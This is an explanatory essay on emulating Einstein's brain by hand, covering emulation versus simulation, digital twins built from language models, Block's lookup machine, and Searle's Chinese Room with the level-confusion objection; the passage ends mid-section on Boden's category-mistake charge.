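# Emulating Einstein's brain: who gives the answers, and does the Chinese Room confuse two levels?

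## What does it mean to emulate Einstein's brain, and what is in dispute?

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett included Hofstadter's dialogue "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain" in *The Mind's I* (1981), their anthology of fiction and essays about the self. In the dialogue, Hofstadter imagines a book that records Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. A reader who follows the book's rules obtains replies of the kind Einstein might have given. But Einstein died in 1955, and the reader has only been following rules, so it is not obvious whose replies they are, or whether they are anyone's.

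This case raises two old philosophical questions. The first is whether a machine, or a person doing a machine's work, could create a mind by following rules. The second is what makes a later person the same person as an earlier one. People can disagree about both questions even if they agree about everything that happens with the book, including which pages and numbers are used and which words come out.

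In a simple version of such a book, each neuron has a page that lists its present charge, the threshold at which it fires, and the neurons it connects to, with a strength for each connection. Suppose page 12 shows a charge of 7 and a threshold of 10, and the neuron on page 5, which connects to it with a strength of 4, has just fired. The reader adds 4 to 7 and gets 11, which is over the threshold, so the neuron on page 12 fires too. He resets its charge to zero and does the same kind of sum for every neuron on its list. He starts by writing the question into the pages for the neurons that lead from the ear, and finishes by reading words off the pages for the neurons that move the mouth. The book also needs rules for changing the connection strengths as he goes, or the replies would show no lasting memory of questions asked hours earlier.

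### What counts as an emulation

The reader is carrying out an emulation, which means he runs a step-by-step model of a system's inner workings that is detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. The emulator is whatever carries out the steps. It can be a computer or a human being, though "operator" is the more natural word for a human.

People who work on brains distinguish emulation from simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes the distinction from a roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008. Under the report's definitions, a simulation matches the outputs of its target but need not produce them in the same way. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons.

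Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, because a diary holds far less information than is needed to determine the state of the writer's brain. A true emulation would find the memory trace or report that there is none. The same goes for a model trained on Einstein's letters and papers. The statistics of his prose would explain its replies, so there would be no need to suppose that any process in it resembled what went on in Einstein's head. The book in the dialogue rules out that explanation, which is why philosophers find it the more interesting case.

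Zanichelli and colleagues treat an emulation's faithfulness as a quantitative matter, separate from whether it counts as an emulation at all. They regard it as an open empirical question which details a faithful emulation would need. Neurons and synapses may be enough, or it may also need glial cells, hormones, or the diffusion of signalling molecules. The one-page-per-neuron scheme above is close to what neuroscientists call an integrate-and-fire model, which is a relatively simple kind. More elaborate models track the ion channels in each cell's membrane.

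Not everyone distinguishes "simulation" from "emulation". In his review of the anthology in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher John Searle writes of computer simulations of mental phenomena "whether at the level of brain processes or not", so his denial that simulating a mind produces one applies to emulations too.

Nobody could write the book of Einstein's brain today. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it would take recordings of the neurons at work, which require a living brain, and a map of the wiring, which requires cutting a dead one into very thin slices. When they wrote, no method had recorded individual spikes from more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. Complete wiring maps existed for a small worm and the adult fruit fly. The cost of reconstruction had fallen to roughly $100 a neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish. At that price,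 mapping a brain of a hundred billion neurons would cost ten trillion dollars, without allowing for mammalian neurons being harder to trace. Nobody recorded Einstein's neurons one by one while he was alive, and inferring what neurons do from their wiring alone remains an unsolved problem. The thought experiment assumes the book exists, which is legitimate as long as the argument concerns what would follow if it did.

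### Machines inside machines

Computer science explains how a man with a pencil could, in principle, do the work of a brain. Most machines do one job, but a universal machine can run any program, because it takes in the program as data, like any other input. An ordinary computer is universal, up to the limits of its memory, and so is a person with a rulebook, a pencil and enough paper.

A universal machine can also run a program that describes another machine. The result is a virtual machine, which is one machine realised by another. Playing an old console game on a laptop works this way. The laptop's chip cannot execute the console's instructions directly, so a program reads each instruction, works out what the console would have done, and updates a table of numbers that stands in for the console's memory. The game then runs as it did on the original console. The emulated console can crash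 while the laptop keeps running, but if the laptop shuts down, the emulated console and the game stop too.

We can describe the single process running in that laptop as voltages in a chip, as the console's instructions, or as a plumber jumping over a barrel. Each of these descriptions is a level. The hand emulation also has levels, from the operator's pencil marks up to the modelled neurons and then to the thoughts that the replies express, if they express any. Moving up a level adds nothing to the process, but what is true at one level can be false or senseless at another. It makes no sense, for example, to say that a thought about gravity is smudged the way a pencil mark can be.

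We also describe people on different levels. In the same review, Searle distinguishes the level of common-sense psychology (beliefs, hopes, fears) from the level of neurophysiology, and holds that brain processes cause what we describe in psychological terms. But a reviewer of Hofstadter's later book *I Am a Strange Loop*, in Times Higher Education, called the idea that one can describe the brain on both a neurological and a representational level increasingly popular, "but perhaps nonetheless misguided".

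The emulated console shows that one machine can really exist inside another, but not that a mind can. Nobody doubts that the game on the laptop is a real game, presumably because a game is just moves that obey its rules. People dispute whether there is more to a thought than steps that obey rules.

### One second of Einstein, by hand

Suppose the operator performs one step a second. How long does he need for one second of brain activity?

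There is no settled number of steps, since it depends on how much detail the model has to include. For a round figure, assume a hundred billion neurons (10^11) with ten thousand connections each (10^4), and let the operator consult every connection once. That makes 10^15 steps. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so

10^15 ÷ (3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 3.2 × 10^7 years,

or roughly 30 million years. A reply that took Einstein two seconds to say would take the operator nearly as long as the time since the dinosaurs died out. And the assumption is a generous one. If the model needs each connection a thousand times in the second, the answer is 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

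The time required is a practical obstacle for the operator, but it doesn't undermine the idea. Eight billion people sharing the 10^15 steps evenly, without waiting for one another, would finish in about a day and a half. A computer that performed 10^15 steps a second would keep pace with the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues mention feasibility studies on large clusters of graphics processors that already approach the scale of a human brain, though with much simplified neurons. They identify memory and communication between processors, ahead of raw processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for mammalian brains.

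Still, the calculation is useful because so much of this debate depends on what people find absurd. People who picture a man with a notepad, and feel sure that nobody but him is there, are imagining a few minutes of writing, which would not emulate even a millionth of a second of anyone's brain activity. The calculation doesn't show that somebody else is there, because the writing may produce no mind however long it continues. It does make it harder to argue that the replies are the operator's own. At one step a second, emulating one second of Einstein's brain activity would take more than six hundred thousand operators in succession, each working fifty years without sleep. If anyone is thinking the thought, it can hardly be one of them in particular.

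### Four claims that are easy to run together

In the introduction to their anthology, Hofstadter and Dennett describe subjects as beings "to whom things can be one way or another". There is something it is like to be a subject, but not to be a brick or a pocket calculator. For the case of the book, we can add that the subject is the one who understands, believes or feels, and to whom the answers belong.

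Someone who says that we could talk to Einstein by means of the book may be claiming any or all of the following:

1. The matching claim: the replies are the ones Einstein would have given.
2. The subject claim: some subject gives them.
3. The separateness claim: that subject is not the emulator.
4. The identity claim: that subject is Einstein.

People often slide from the top of this list to the bottom. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) ask which person we ought to emulate first. They assume that the emulation will be indistinguishable from the original brain, then say that it will have the person's memories and values, and soon describe it as "a deathless version of an individual". Yet they also assume that the emulation will carry on separately from the person and have its own experiences. In that case, the original person may well still be alive,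 and is certainly still mortal. Their paper is about selecting candidates, so it would be unfair to expect a theory of personal identity from it, but the phrase goes well beyond their starting assumption. Zanichelli and colleagues are more careful and leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their survey.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If an actor had spent years on Einstein's letters and could answer any question just as Einstein would have, the replies would match and a subject would be giving them. But that subject would be the actor, so the separateness claim would be false, and therefore the identity claim would be too. Unlike the actor, the operator of the book doesn't choose his words with Einstein in mind, and may not even know that the book has to do with Einstein. But it takes a further argument to show that someone else is choosing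 them. Searle grants for the sake of argument that the replies match, but denies that this means a subject is giving them. He attacks the subject claim with his Chinese Room, in which a man follows rules for producing Chinese replies and understands none of them. The objection that the Chinese Room confuses two levels relies on the separateness claim.

The introduction to *The Mind's I* illustrates the difference between producing a subject and producing Einstein. A woman stranded on Mars steps into a teleporter, which takes her body apart and sends a molecule-by-molecule blueprint to Earth, where a receiver builds a body from it. The woman who steps out remembers her daughter Sarah and loves her, but begins to wonder whether she is Sarah's mother or a new human being a few hours old. A later model of the machine reads off the blueprint without destroying the original, so one woman goes home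 to Sarah while another is still on Mars. The woman on Earth is clearly a subject, but theories of personal identity disagree about whether she is numerically identical with Sarah's mother (one and the same person, as opposed to someone exactly like her). An emulated Einstein could likewise be a real thinker with Einstein's memories without being Einstein.

The identity claim also doesn't depend on a perfect match. Einstein would have given different answers after a stroke but, on most views, would still have been Einstein, so a slightly defective book might still produce Einstein, but impaired. If someone had given Einstein the finished book, he could have turned the pages himself. The emulator would then have been Einstein, and it is unclear whether the separateness claim and the identity claim could both be true in that case.

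### Computationalism

Most people who infer the subject claim from the matching claim do so because they accept computationalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for having a mind. They argue that Einstein's brain had a mind because of the computation it was performing, and that the emulation has a mind because it performs the same computation.

Searle, who opposes the view, groups three propositions under the label "strong AI": minds are programs, so anything with the right program, inputs and outputs has mental states as literally as we do; the biology of the brain is irrelevant to the study of the mind; and passing the Turing test, by convincing a competent judge in conversation, is conclusive proof of a mind. Computationalism as defined here claims less. It requires only that running a program can be enough for a mind, not that minds are programs, so it leaves open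 what to say about the book while nobody is reading it. It also does not require accepting the Turing test as proof. If a model trained on Einstein's letters convinced every judge, a computationalist could still deny that it has a mind by arguing that it runs the wrong computation.

Searle uses an example to show what the view commits its holders to. He imagines a computer built from millions or billions of old beer cans, driven by levers and windmills, which runs a program that copies the neuron firings involved in thirst. At the end a can pops up with the words "I am thirsty" on it. Searle points out that someone who holds the view cannot say only that the cans might be thirsty for all we know. If the program is right, they must be. This states the commitment fairly, but as an objection it appeals to how silly the idea sounds, and the arithmetic above is a reason not to rely heavily on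 that. Searle doesn't rely on it alone either, since he regards the Chinese Room as the refutation.

Searle does not rule out in advance that a particular computer could think, since its electrical properties might happen to reproduce some of the causal powers by which a brain produces mental states. But he denies that the program would be the reason. So a person could accept the subject claim for some special hardware without being a computationalist. An appeal to the hardware looks hopeless for an emulation done with pencil and paper, since graphite shares no relevant chemistry with a brain. This makes the hand emulation a cleaner test of computationalism than any computer, because if there is a subject there, it is hard to see what could account for it except the computation.

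Computationalism leaves open which subject that would be. The argument that such a subject exists also depends on the premise that the emulation performs the same computation as Einstein's brain, which is true only if the book leaves out nothing that matters.

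## Would the answers be the ones Einstein would have given?

Whether the emulation's replies match Einstein's depends on what counts as a match, and there are at least three possible standards. The strictest is that the emulation uses exactly the words he would have used. A looser one is that it gives each answer with the same probability as he would have, so if Einstein would have accepted an invitation nine times in ten, the emulation does too. The loosest is that its answers differ from his no more than his own would have differed from one day to the next.

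Einstein himself would fail the first test, because neurons are noisy. A signal that reaches a synapse often fails to cross it, partly by chance. If someone could return his brain to exactly the same state and repeat the question, he might well answer with a different sentence. The book can allow for this by telling the operator when to roll dice, but the rolls won't match what would have happened at Einstein's synapses.

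New experience makes the two diverge even faster. Suppose the book records Einstein's brain in early 1955, and the first thing the operator writes into the ear neurons is news of later experiments on entangled particles. Einstein never heard of them, so he left no remark to compare with the reply. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, a preprint about AI copies of personalities, calls this kind of divergence innocent, because the original would also have turned out differently under different circumstances. He compares a person's individual responses to the weather, which nobody can forecast for a given day next year, and their overall pattern to the climate, which is predictable. On his view, a copy should have the same probability of each response as the person, given the same history and situation. The condition about history and situation is needed because two people can say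 yes equally often overall but to different questions.

Brunet also proposes a way of scoring copies. A judge reads or takes part in conversations with the original and the copy and has to say which is which. If the judge is right a fraction *p* of the time, the judge's advantage is |2*p* − 1|, and the copy's score is 1 minus that advantage. If the judge is right three times in four, the advantage is 0.5 and the copy scores 0.5; if the judge is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, the copy scores 1. The score depends on who is judging and for how long, since a stranger with five minutes is much less able to tell the two apart than a wife with six months. Brunet knows of no published study in which judges talked to a copy over weeks or months.

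### A ceiling set by Einstein himself

The third standard is the one researchers mostly use, and a small example shows both why it is fair and where it goes wrong. Suppose that on any given day Einstein says yes to a sailing trip with probability 0.9, independently of what he said the day before. The probability that his answers on two days agree is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

An emulation with exactly his dispositions would therefore agree with him 82 percent of the time. The other 18 percent should not count against it, because he would disagree with himself just as often. If a cruder copy agreed with him on 73 percent of such questions, its fair score would be 73/82, or 89 percent.

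But a machine that always says yes would agree with him 90 percent of the time, more often than he agrees with himself. It would still be a worse likeness than the emulation, because it would never stay ashore, as he sometimes does. So a person's agreement with himself is an upper limit only for copies that vary as he does, and a copy can score high on the third standard without meeting the second.

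People sometimes answer the same question differently on different occasions, which limits how closely we can expect an emulation's answers to match the original person's. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked 1,052 adults the same questions from a long-running American social survey twice, two weeks apart. On average, people repeated their earlier answer 79.5 percent of the time.

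### What the book would have to contain

To get the probabilities right, an emulation has to capture everything that shapes them, and a wiring diagram doesn't. The evidence comes from *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with 300 neurons. In one experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often took routes that the wiring map did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 such signalling molecules (neuropeptides).

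Electron microscope images show where the synapses are, but reveal little about the transmitters and receptors that determine how strongly one neuron affects another. As it runs, an emulation would also have to adjust the strengths of its connections, grow new connections and prune old ones.

Then there is the body. Is it enough to connect Einstein's emulated brain to a standard simulated body, or must it be his?

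People still talk like themselves after losing a limb, becoming paralysed or having a heart transplant. This suggests that a standard simulated body that supplies plausible signals should be enough, at least for answering questions in words. But a brain spends decades adjusting to one particular body, whose hormones, heartbeat and fatigue affect mood and attention. An emulated Einstein who never got hungry or tired might sound right at first, then gradually less like himself.

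I suspect both are right about different tests. In a short typed conversation with a stranger, a copy with a standard body would probably pass. Over years with somebody who knew him, small differences in mood would have time to grow into differences of habit and opinion. Brunet conjectures that a copy's surroundings would also affect it gradually. If a copy knows that its operator can undo whatever happens to it, he thinks it may not develop the caution and commitment of someone whose mistakes are permanent. He offers this as a hypothesis to test, and it would fail if a copy could easily fake the signs of having something to lose.

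### Worms, fish and flies

No emulation of any animal meets even the loosest standard across the animal's whole behaviour. The OpenWorm project's simulated worm body crawls, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that learning and following chemical or temperature gradients are still goals. A newer model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's zigzag path. Models of larval zebrafish predict the activity of a circuit that controls the eyes, and virtual fish swim along with a moving scene as real ones do. Whole-brain models of the adult fruit fly correctly predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming.

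Reconstructions of mammal brains are far behind. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The human equivalent is about the same size and has some 16,000 identified cells. People had fully checked 104 of them when the report on it came out.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems drew wide attention with a virtual fly. The company claimed to have connected a complete brain emulation to a simulated body, as The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something more limited. The brain is a network of about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections, and the body is a published model of a generic fly. The fly follows taste cues to food, stops to clean its antennae when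 virtual dust builds up, and eats. But a handful of the brain's output neurons do all the steering. They act on separate controllers that had learned to walk by imitating real flies, and the team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects them. The visual neurons are active but barely influence the fly's behaviour. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, so this fly cannot approach food differently when it is full.

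In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) tested how much of such a performance comes from the brain model. They connected the wiring of the worm, which has no legs, to the body of a fly, and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor neuron activity into leg movements. The result walks very much like a fly, but the training produced the walk, so it isn't evidence about either animal. They write that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity".

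If the emulated neurons that control Einstein's mouth produced only a mumble, engineers might add a language model, trained on his letters, to turn it into sentences. Those sentences might sound like Einstein even if the emulated brain were a worm's. The emulation therefore needs a simple, fixed rule for converting neural activity into words, so that any wit in the answers comes from the emulated brain.

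The problem also appeared in many fly videos posted in September 2026. After a research institute released the wiring of a male fly's nervous system, people posted clips of fly brains playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the source code and found that most of the demonstrations he could check did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber clip, which shows a fly playing a rhythm game, said the system was overtrained on a single track and made little use of what the fly sees.

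### Every conversation in advance

A system could match Einstein's answers perfectly without any model of a brain. The philosopher Ned Block described one in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981).

Block notes that a typed conversation of limited length, say an hour, is a finite string of characters, and that there are only finitely many such strings. Most are gibberish, but in some, one side's contributions make sense throughout. Block imagines that a large team of programmers picks out all of these and stores them in a machine. The judge types an opening remark, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, chooses one and types its second line, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth line of one of those. It continues this way until the hour is up. The programmers have allowed for everything the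 judge could type, so the machine always has a sensible reply.

Block's machine can also have a personality. Block imagines programmers writing the replies that an aunt of his would have given, and they could just as well write Einstein's. To reproduce the distribution of Einstein's replies, they could store several for each remark and set how often the machine chooses each one.

Block says this machine has about as much intelligence as a toaster. It only looks up the right line, so it does no arithmetic when asked for a sum and recalls nothing when asked about Zurich. Only the programmers, who wrote the replies, needed intelligence. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it, so no test of behaviour alone can define intelligence.

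Block accepts the objection that nobody could build his machine in practice. If the judge has a thousand sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, there are a million possible histories after two turns and 10^81 after 27, which is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. By contrast, a book that models neurons needs entries for about 10^15 connections, and it doesn't need a thousand times as many pages to answer one more question. Block's argument needs only that his machine is conceivable, since its target is a claim about what intelligence *is*.

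The reply succeeds against that target, but the objection still has some force for anyone who wants to know what produces a real conversation. A system of ordinary size that can sustain a conversation for hours cannot be looking up whole conversations, so it must be working out its answers somehow.

To make the table, the programmers need to know what Einstein would have said in every possible conversation, and emulating him through all of them may be the only sure way to find out. If emulating Einstein produces a subject, then there was a subject while the table was being made, even if there is none when the machine looks up the answers. That earlier subject doesn't make the machine a subject, because the machine only replays recorded answers.

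### Imitations built from interviews

Language models fall between the table and the emulation because they compute their answers but are not copied from a brain. Researchers now use them to imitate particular people, usually by prompting a model with a long record of someone's words or answers and telling it to respond as that person would. They call the result a digital twin.

Park and colleagues made the best-known early attempt. An AI interviewer talked to each of their 1,052 participants for about two hours, and a language model then predicted the person's survey answers from the transcript. The 2024 version of the study reported accuracy at 85 percent of the participants' own consistency. A revision in 2026 reran the test with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives a fuller picture:

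| What the prediction used | Agreement with the person's survey answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The group's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5% |

The best of these imitations reaches 92 percent of the human figure (72.8/79.5), but giving everybody the most common answer already reaches 75 percent of it. When the same participants played economic games for real money, the simulations built from their interviews predicted a person's choices no better than the group average did.

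Digital twins have looked less accurate in larger datasets. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published the answers of more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions each, so that anyone could build twins from them. The first twins scored about 72 percent on questions held back for testing, or 88 percent of the participants' own consistency. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy by distance, so a twin that answers 6 where the human answered 5 on a seven-point scale gets 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only 14 demographic facts about each person, 0.734 for one given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

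Nearly all of the twins' success came from predicting how people in general respond. Peng and colleagues also checked whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. The average correlation was about 0.20, where 1 would be perfect. That is weak, though better than the 0.08 the model achieved with no personal information.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* why averages can hide this. Shuffling the twins' answers at random among the participants would leave the average unchanged, even though each twin's answers would no longer have any connection to its human. The team rebuilt 12 behavioural studies with the public twins and found that twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about which people differed from the average. Newer models and richer information improved some results,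 but did not reliably improve the ones that would let researchers question fewer people.

The interview-based simulations do better on this point. In the revised study, simulations built from interviews and surveys matched their own person's answers 73 percent of the time and a generic simulation's answers 64 percent of the time, so they reflected something individual. This result covers survey answers about politics, religion and family, and we should be cautious about extending it to what people do.

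An Einstein twin would be even harder to assess. Nobody can ask Einstein the same questions two weeks apart to see how consistently he answers, so we wouldn't know how closely a twin could be expected to match him. A tester could withhold some of his letters and check whether the twin predicts their contents, but the letters are widely published, and the underlying model was very likely trained on them.

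### Reading the process off the replies

Park and colleagues estimate that the interview transcripts used in the simulations contain an explicit answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. When a participant mentions being enrolled in school, for example, the model infers that she probably has no supervisor at work. She gives the same answer without inferring it from her transcript, and the two agree because both answers depend on the same fact about her life.

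A match is therefore evidence that the replies draw on information about Einstein. Its strength depends on what else could explain the match. If the emulation describes a childhood scene that appears in no known record, and a newly discovered letter later confirms it, then a lucky guess and a well-read imitator are both poor explanations. The information must have come from Einstein's brain by some route.

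Even that would not show that the process takes the same steps as his brain. In *A theory of neural emulators*, Mitelut (2024) conjectures that models trained only to predict an animal's neural activity and behaviour could become indistinguishable from the animal, even if no one had understood or copied its mechanism. He notes that surgeons can already trigger emotions and images by stimulating a patient's brain from outside. This is weak support, because the stimulated brain still has all its own circuits. Still, a transcript could not rule out such a model.

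Disturbing the system and seeing how it fails would be more informative. Zanichelli and colleagues want future emulations to be tested under controlled interventions as well as on their ordinary behaviour. For example, a tester could change the modelled synapses as alcohol changes real ones and check whether Einstein's speech slurs. Block's machine has no synapses to change, and would keep giving sober answers unless its programmers had also written drunk ones. Anyone can read the steps in the book of Einstein's brain, so there is no need to guess the process from the replies.

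## Does the Chinese Room confuse the emulator with the mind it emulates?

The operator of the Einstein book can check every sum on its pages and still not know what the replies mean. Searle's best-known argument, the Chinese Room, uses a similar situation, although the program he had in mind was much simpler than a brain emulation.

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In a story of this kind, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People who hear this will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, though nobody has told them so. Schank's programs could give the same answer by using stored general information about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle calls strong AI held that a computer running such a program literally understood the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds,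 Brains and Programs*, argued that the computer understood nothing.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching symbols in one batch with symbols in another by shape alone, and for passing certain symbols back out of the room. Without his knowledge, the people outside call the first batch a script (Schank's term for the background information), the second a story, the third questions, and the symbols he passes out answers. They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that his Chinese answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. To a reader outside, they are as good as his English answers, but he has no idea what the Chinese stories are about.

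Searle says that in the Chinese case he *is* the computer. He has everything a program could give a computer, and he understands nothing, so he concludes that a computer running the same program understands nothing either.

Searle says the details of Schank's programs don't matter to his argument, which covers any computer simulation of human mental life. He explicitly applies it to a program that copies the neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain. If he is right, the argument also applies to the book of Einstein's brain, and the operator's ignorance of physics can show that nobody is thinking about physics.

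### The unstated premise

Searle later insisted that his critics say exactly which of his axioms or derivations they reject, in a passage that Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, quotes at the start. That is a reasonable thing to ask. Written out in steps, the argument from the room goes like this:

1. If computationalism is true, some program would produce an understanding of Chinese whenever anyone or anything ran it.
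2. An operator who knows no Chinese could run that program by hand.
3. Running it would not give the operator any understanding of Chinese.
4. If running the program produced an understanding of Chinese, that understanding would be the operator's.
5. So the operator could run the program without producing any understanding of Chinese.
6. So computationalism is false.

The conclusion follows if the first four steps are true. Searle argues for the operator's ignorance at length but never states step 4, which we can call the ownership premise. He needs it because the operator's ignorance alone implies nothing about anyone else.

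The ownership premise is easy to miss because it can be part of the wording of another step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the argument in three lines. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it "thereby comes to understand Chinese". The second is that the man runs the program and doesn't come to understand Chinese, and the third concludes that strong AI is false. The first line already assumes that whatever runs the program is what would understand, so this version has no separate ownership premise.

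Searle had some excuse for assuming this. People in AI did say that computers understood things, and in the room the man does the computer's job. The title of a paper Schank published in 1978 credits a computer with understanding, while the text credits the program. Searle's argument looks good against someone who thinks that the processor itself understands. But computationalism requires only that running the right program be enough for a mind, not that the mind belong to whoever or whatever runs it.

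According to the level-confusion objection, Searle infers what the emulated mind lacks from what the emulator lacks. Those who make the objection agree that the operator understands no Chinese, but reject the ownership premise. Defenders of the systems reply also name a different owner. They say the operator is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese although he doesn't. The philosopher Georges Rey compares the operator to a computer's central processor. But one can reject the ownership premise without accepting the systems reply. Some philosophers think the subject would be a virtual person, distinct from both the operator and the system, and a sceptic can find Searle's reasoning faulty while thinking there would be no subject at all.

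In 1948, long before Searle, Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a list of simple instructions that a person could follow without knowing the game. Such a person might write down "N–QB7" without realising that he had moved a knight, but his ignorance wouldn't mean that no chess was being played. Chess is an easier case than understanding, because a move can be legal without anyone being conscious of anything. Still, the example shows that an operator can bring something about without knowing what it is.

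### Solving Einstein's equation by hand

Bruno Marchal (2007), a Belgian logician, applied the objection to Einstein in a January post to the Everything List, an internet discussion group. He wrote that he could solve Einstein's gravity equation if someone gave him a correct description of Einstein's brain and enough time to process it. He would be like the man in Searle's room, who can "talk" Chinese without understanding any. Marchal says Searle confuses the emulated Chinese speaker's understanding with the simulator's lack of it, and calls this "Searle's fundamental error." The post is mostly about arithmetic, where one formal theory can reproduce the reasoning of a stronger theory without accepting its conclusions. Marchal doesn't usually press the point about Searle, because he thinks Hofstadter and Dennett dealt with it well enough in *The Mind's I*.

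The Einstein example has an advantage over the Chinese one because a logician could eventually learn enough physics to follow a solution, whereas an operator who knows no Chinese can't understand the replies. Suppose Marchal finishes writing out the solution on Monday but understands it only on Friday, after reading it several times as he would read anyone else's work. Then whatever produced the solution didn't depend on his understanding it, and the solution would be just as correct if he never read it.

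Marchal says that the emulated Einstein understood it on Monday. Searle would say that nobody did, just as nobody inside a pocket calculator understands multiplication. The example is compatible with both answers. It gives us a good reason not to look for the understanding in Marchal the emulator, but Marchal the author goes further when he attributes "genuine personal understanding" to the emulated speaker. For that he needs computationalism, or some other reason to think that emulating a mind produces one.

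### The demon and the woman

Hofstadter signed the reflections on Searle's paper in *The Mind's I* with his initials, though he writes as "we" and Dennett later defended the text as their joint work. The reflections illustrate the two levels with two characters, a male demon who runs the simulation and the Chinese-speaking woman he simulates. If we ask the demon in English whether he understands Chinese, he says no, but if we ask the woman in Chinese, she says yes. The objection to Searle is that he tells us to listen only to the demon.

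According to the reflections, this is tempting mainly because the demon resembles us. He is our size, speaks our language and works at about our speed, whereas the woman would take perhaps a century over each answer. To show how much depends on such features, the reflections describe a machine for generating thought experiments. Its five knobs control the simulation's material, its level of detail in modelling the brain, its physical size, the size and nature of the demon, and the demon's speed. One setting, with paper as the material and concepts as the level of detail, gives the Chinese Room, and another gives the conversation with Einstein's brain.

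A third comes from the philosopher John Haugeland. A woman's neurons have lost the ability to pass neurotransmitters to one another, but a tiny demon lives in her brain. Whenever a neuron would have released neurotransmitters, he tickles the next neuron, with exactly the same effect on it. He moves between synapses in trillionths of a second, so her brain works just as it would if she were healthy. Does she still think?

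Searle says that the woman understands, because her neurons still have the right causal powers and only need some help. He repeated this in his 1982 review in The New York Review of Books, where the woman speaks Chinese. He finds it obvious that she would understand it if the demon fully restored the powers of her brain. So in this case Searle listens to the woman. The reflections imagine the demon shouting that she is just a puppet and that his tickling causes everything she does.

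Searle himself says the woman understands Chinese, even though the demon makes every connection and need not know any Chinese. That is awkward for the ownership premise. Searle denies that it commits him to the systems reply, and he seems to be right. He thinks the woman understands because she still has neurons, while defenders of the systems reply would allow a system made of any material. But he can no longer treat the ownership premise as a general rule. To deny that there is understanding in the Chinese Room, he has to argue that paper and a man lack something that neurons have. That may be true, but the man's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence for it.

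The reflections then enlarge the woman's brain to the size of the Earth, and make the demon a man of ordinary size who works at an ordinary pace. The woman is now much harder to picture than the man trudging between neurons the size of buildings. Searle could consistently say that she still understands, as long as the enlarged neurons keep their powers, so the case poses little challenge to his theory. It poses more of a challenge to the intuition that a slow human operator must be the only one there, since none of these changes should make the woman disappear.

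In *Searle's Inside Man*, the blogger Zinbiel suggests a way to keep the emulator and the emulated mind apart. The room has one slot for English and one for Chinese, and a questioner asks through each whether the respondent knows what the conversation has been about. The operator answers the English question from his own memory, so every step leading to the answer takes place inside his head. He writes that the conversation looked like Chinese, but he has no idea what it was about. He uses the rulebook to process the Chinese question, and the resulting answer is that of course the respondent knows. When Searle reports that there is no understanding in the room, he is relying on the answer from the English slot. Zinbiel compares the operator to someone reviewing a film after watching it one pixel at a time.

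Tracing the causes this way shows that the operator's answer isn't a report on the Chinese conversation, but it doesn't show that the Chinese answer is one. Block's machine, which looks up whole conversations, would also output "Of course I knew", even though nobody in it would know anything.

### Does a brain understand English?

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden accused Searle of a category mistake in 1988. The term comes from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In his standard example, a visitor sees all the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The visitor wrongly assumes that the university is one more item of the same kind.

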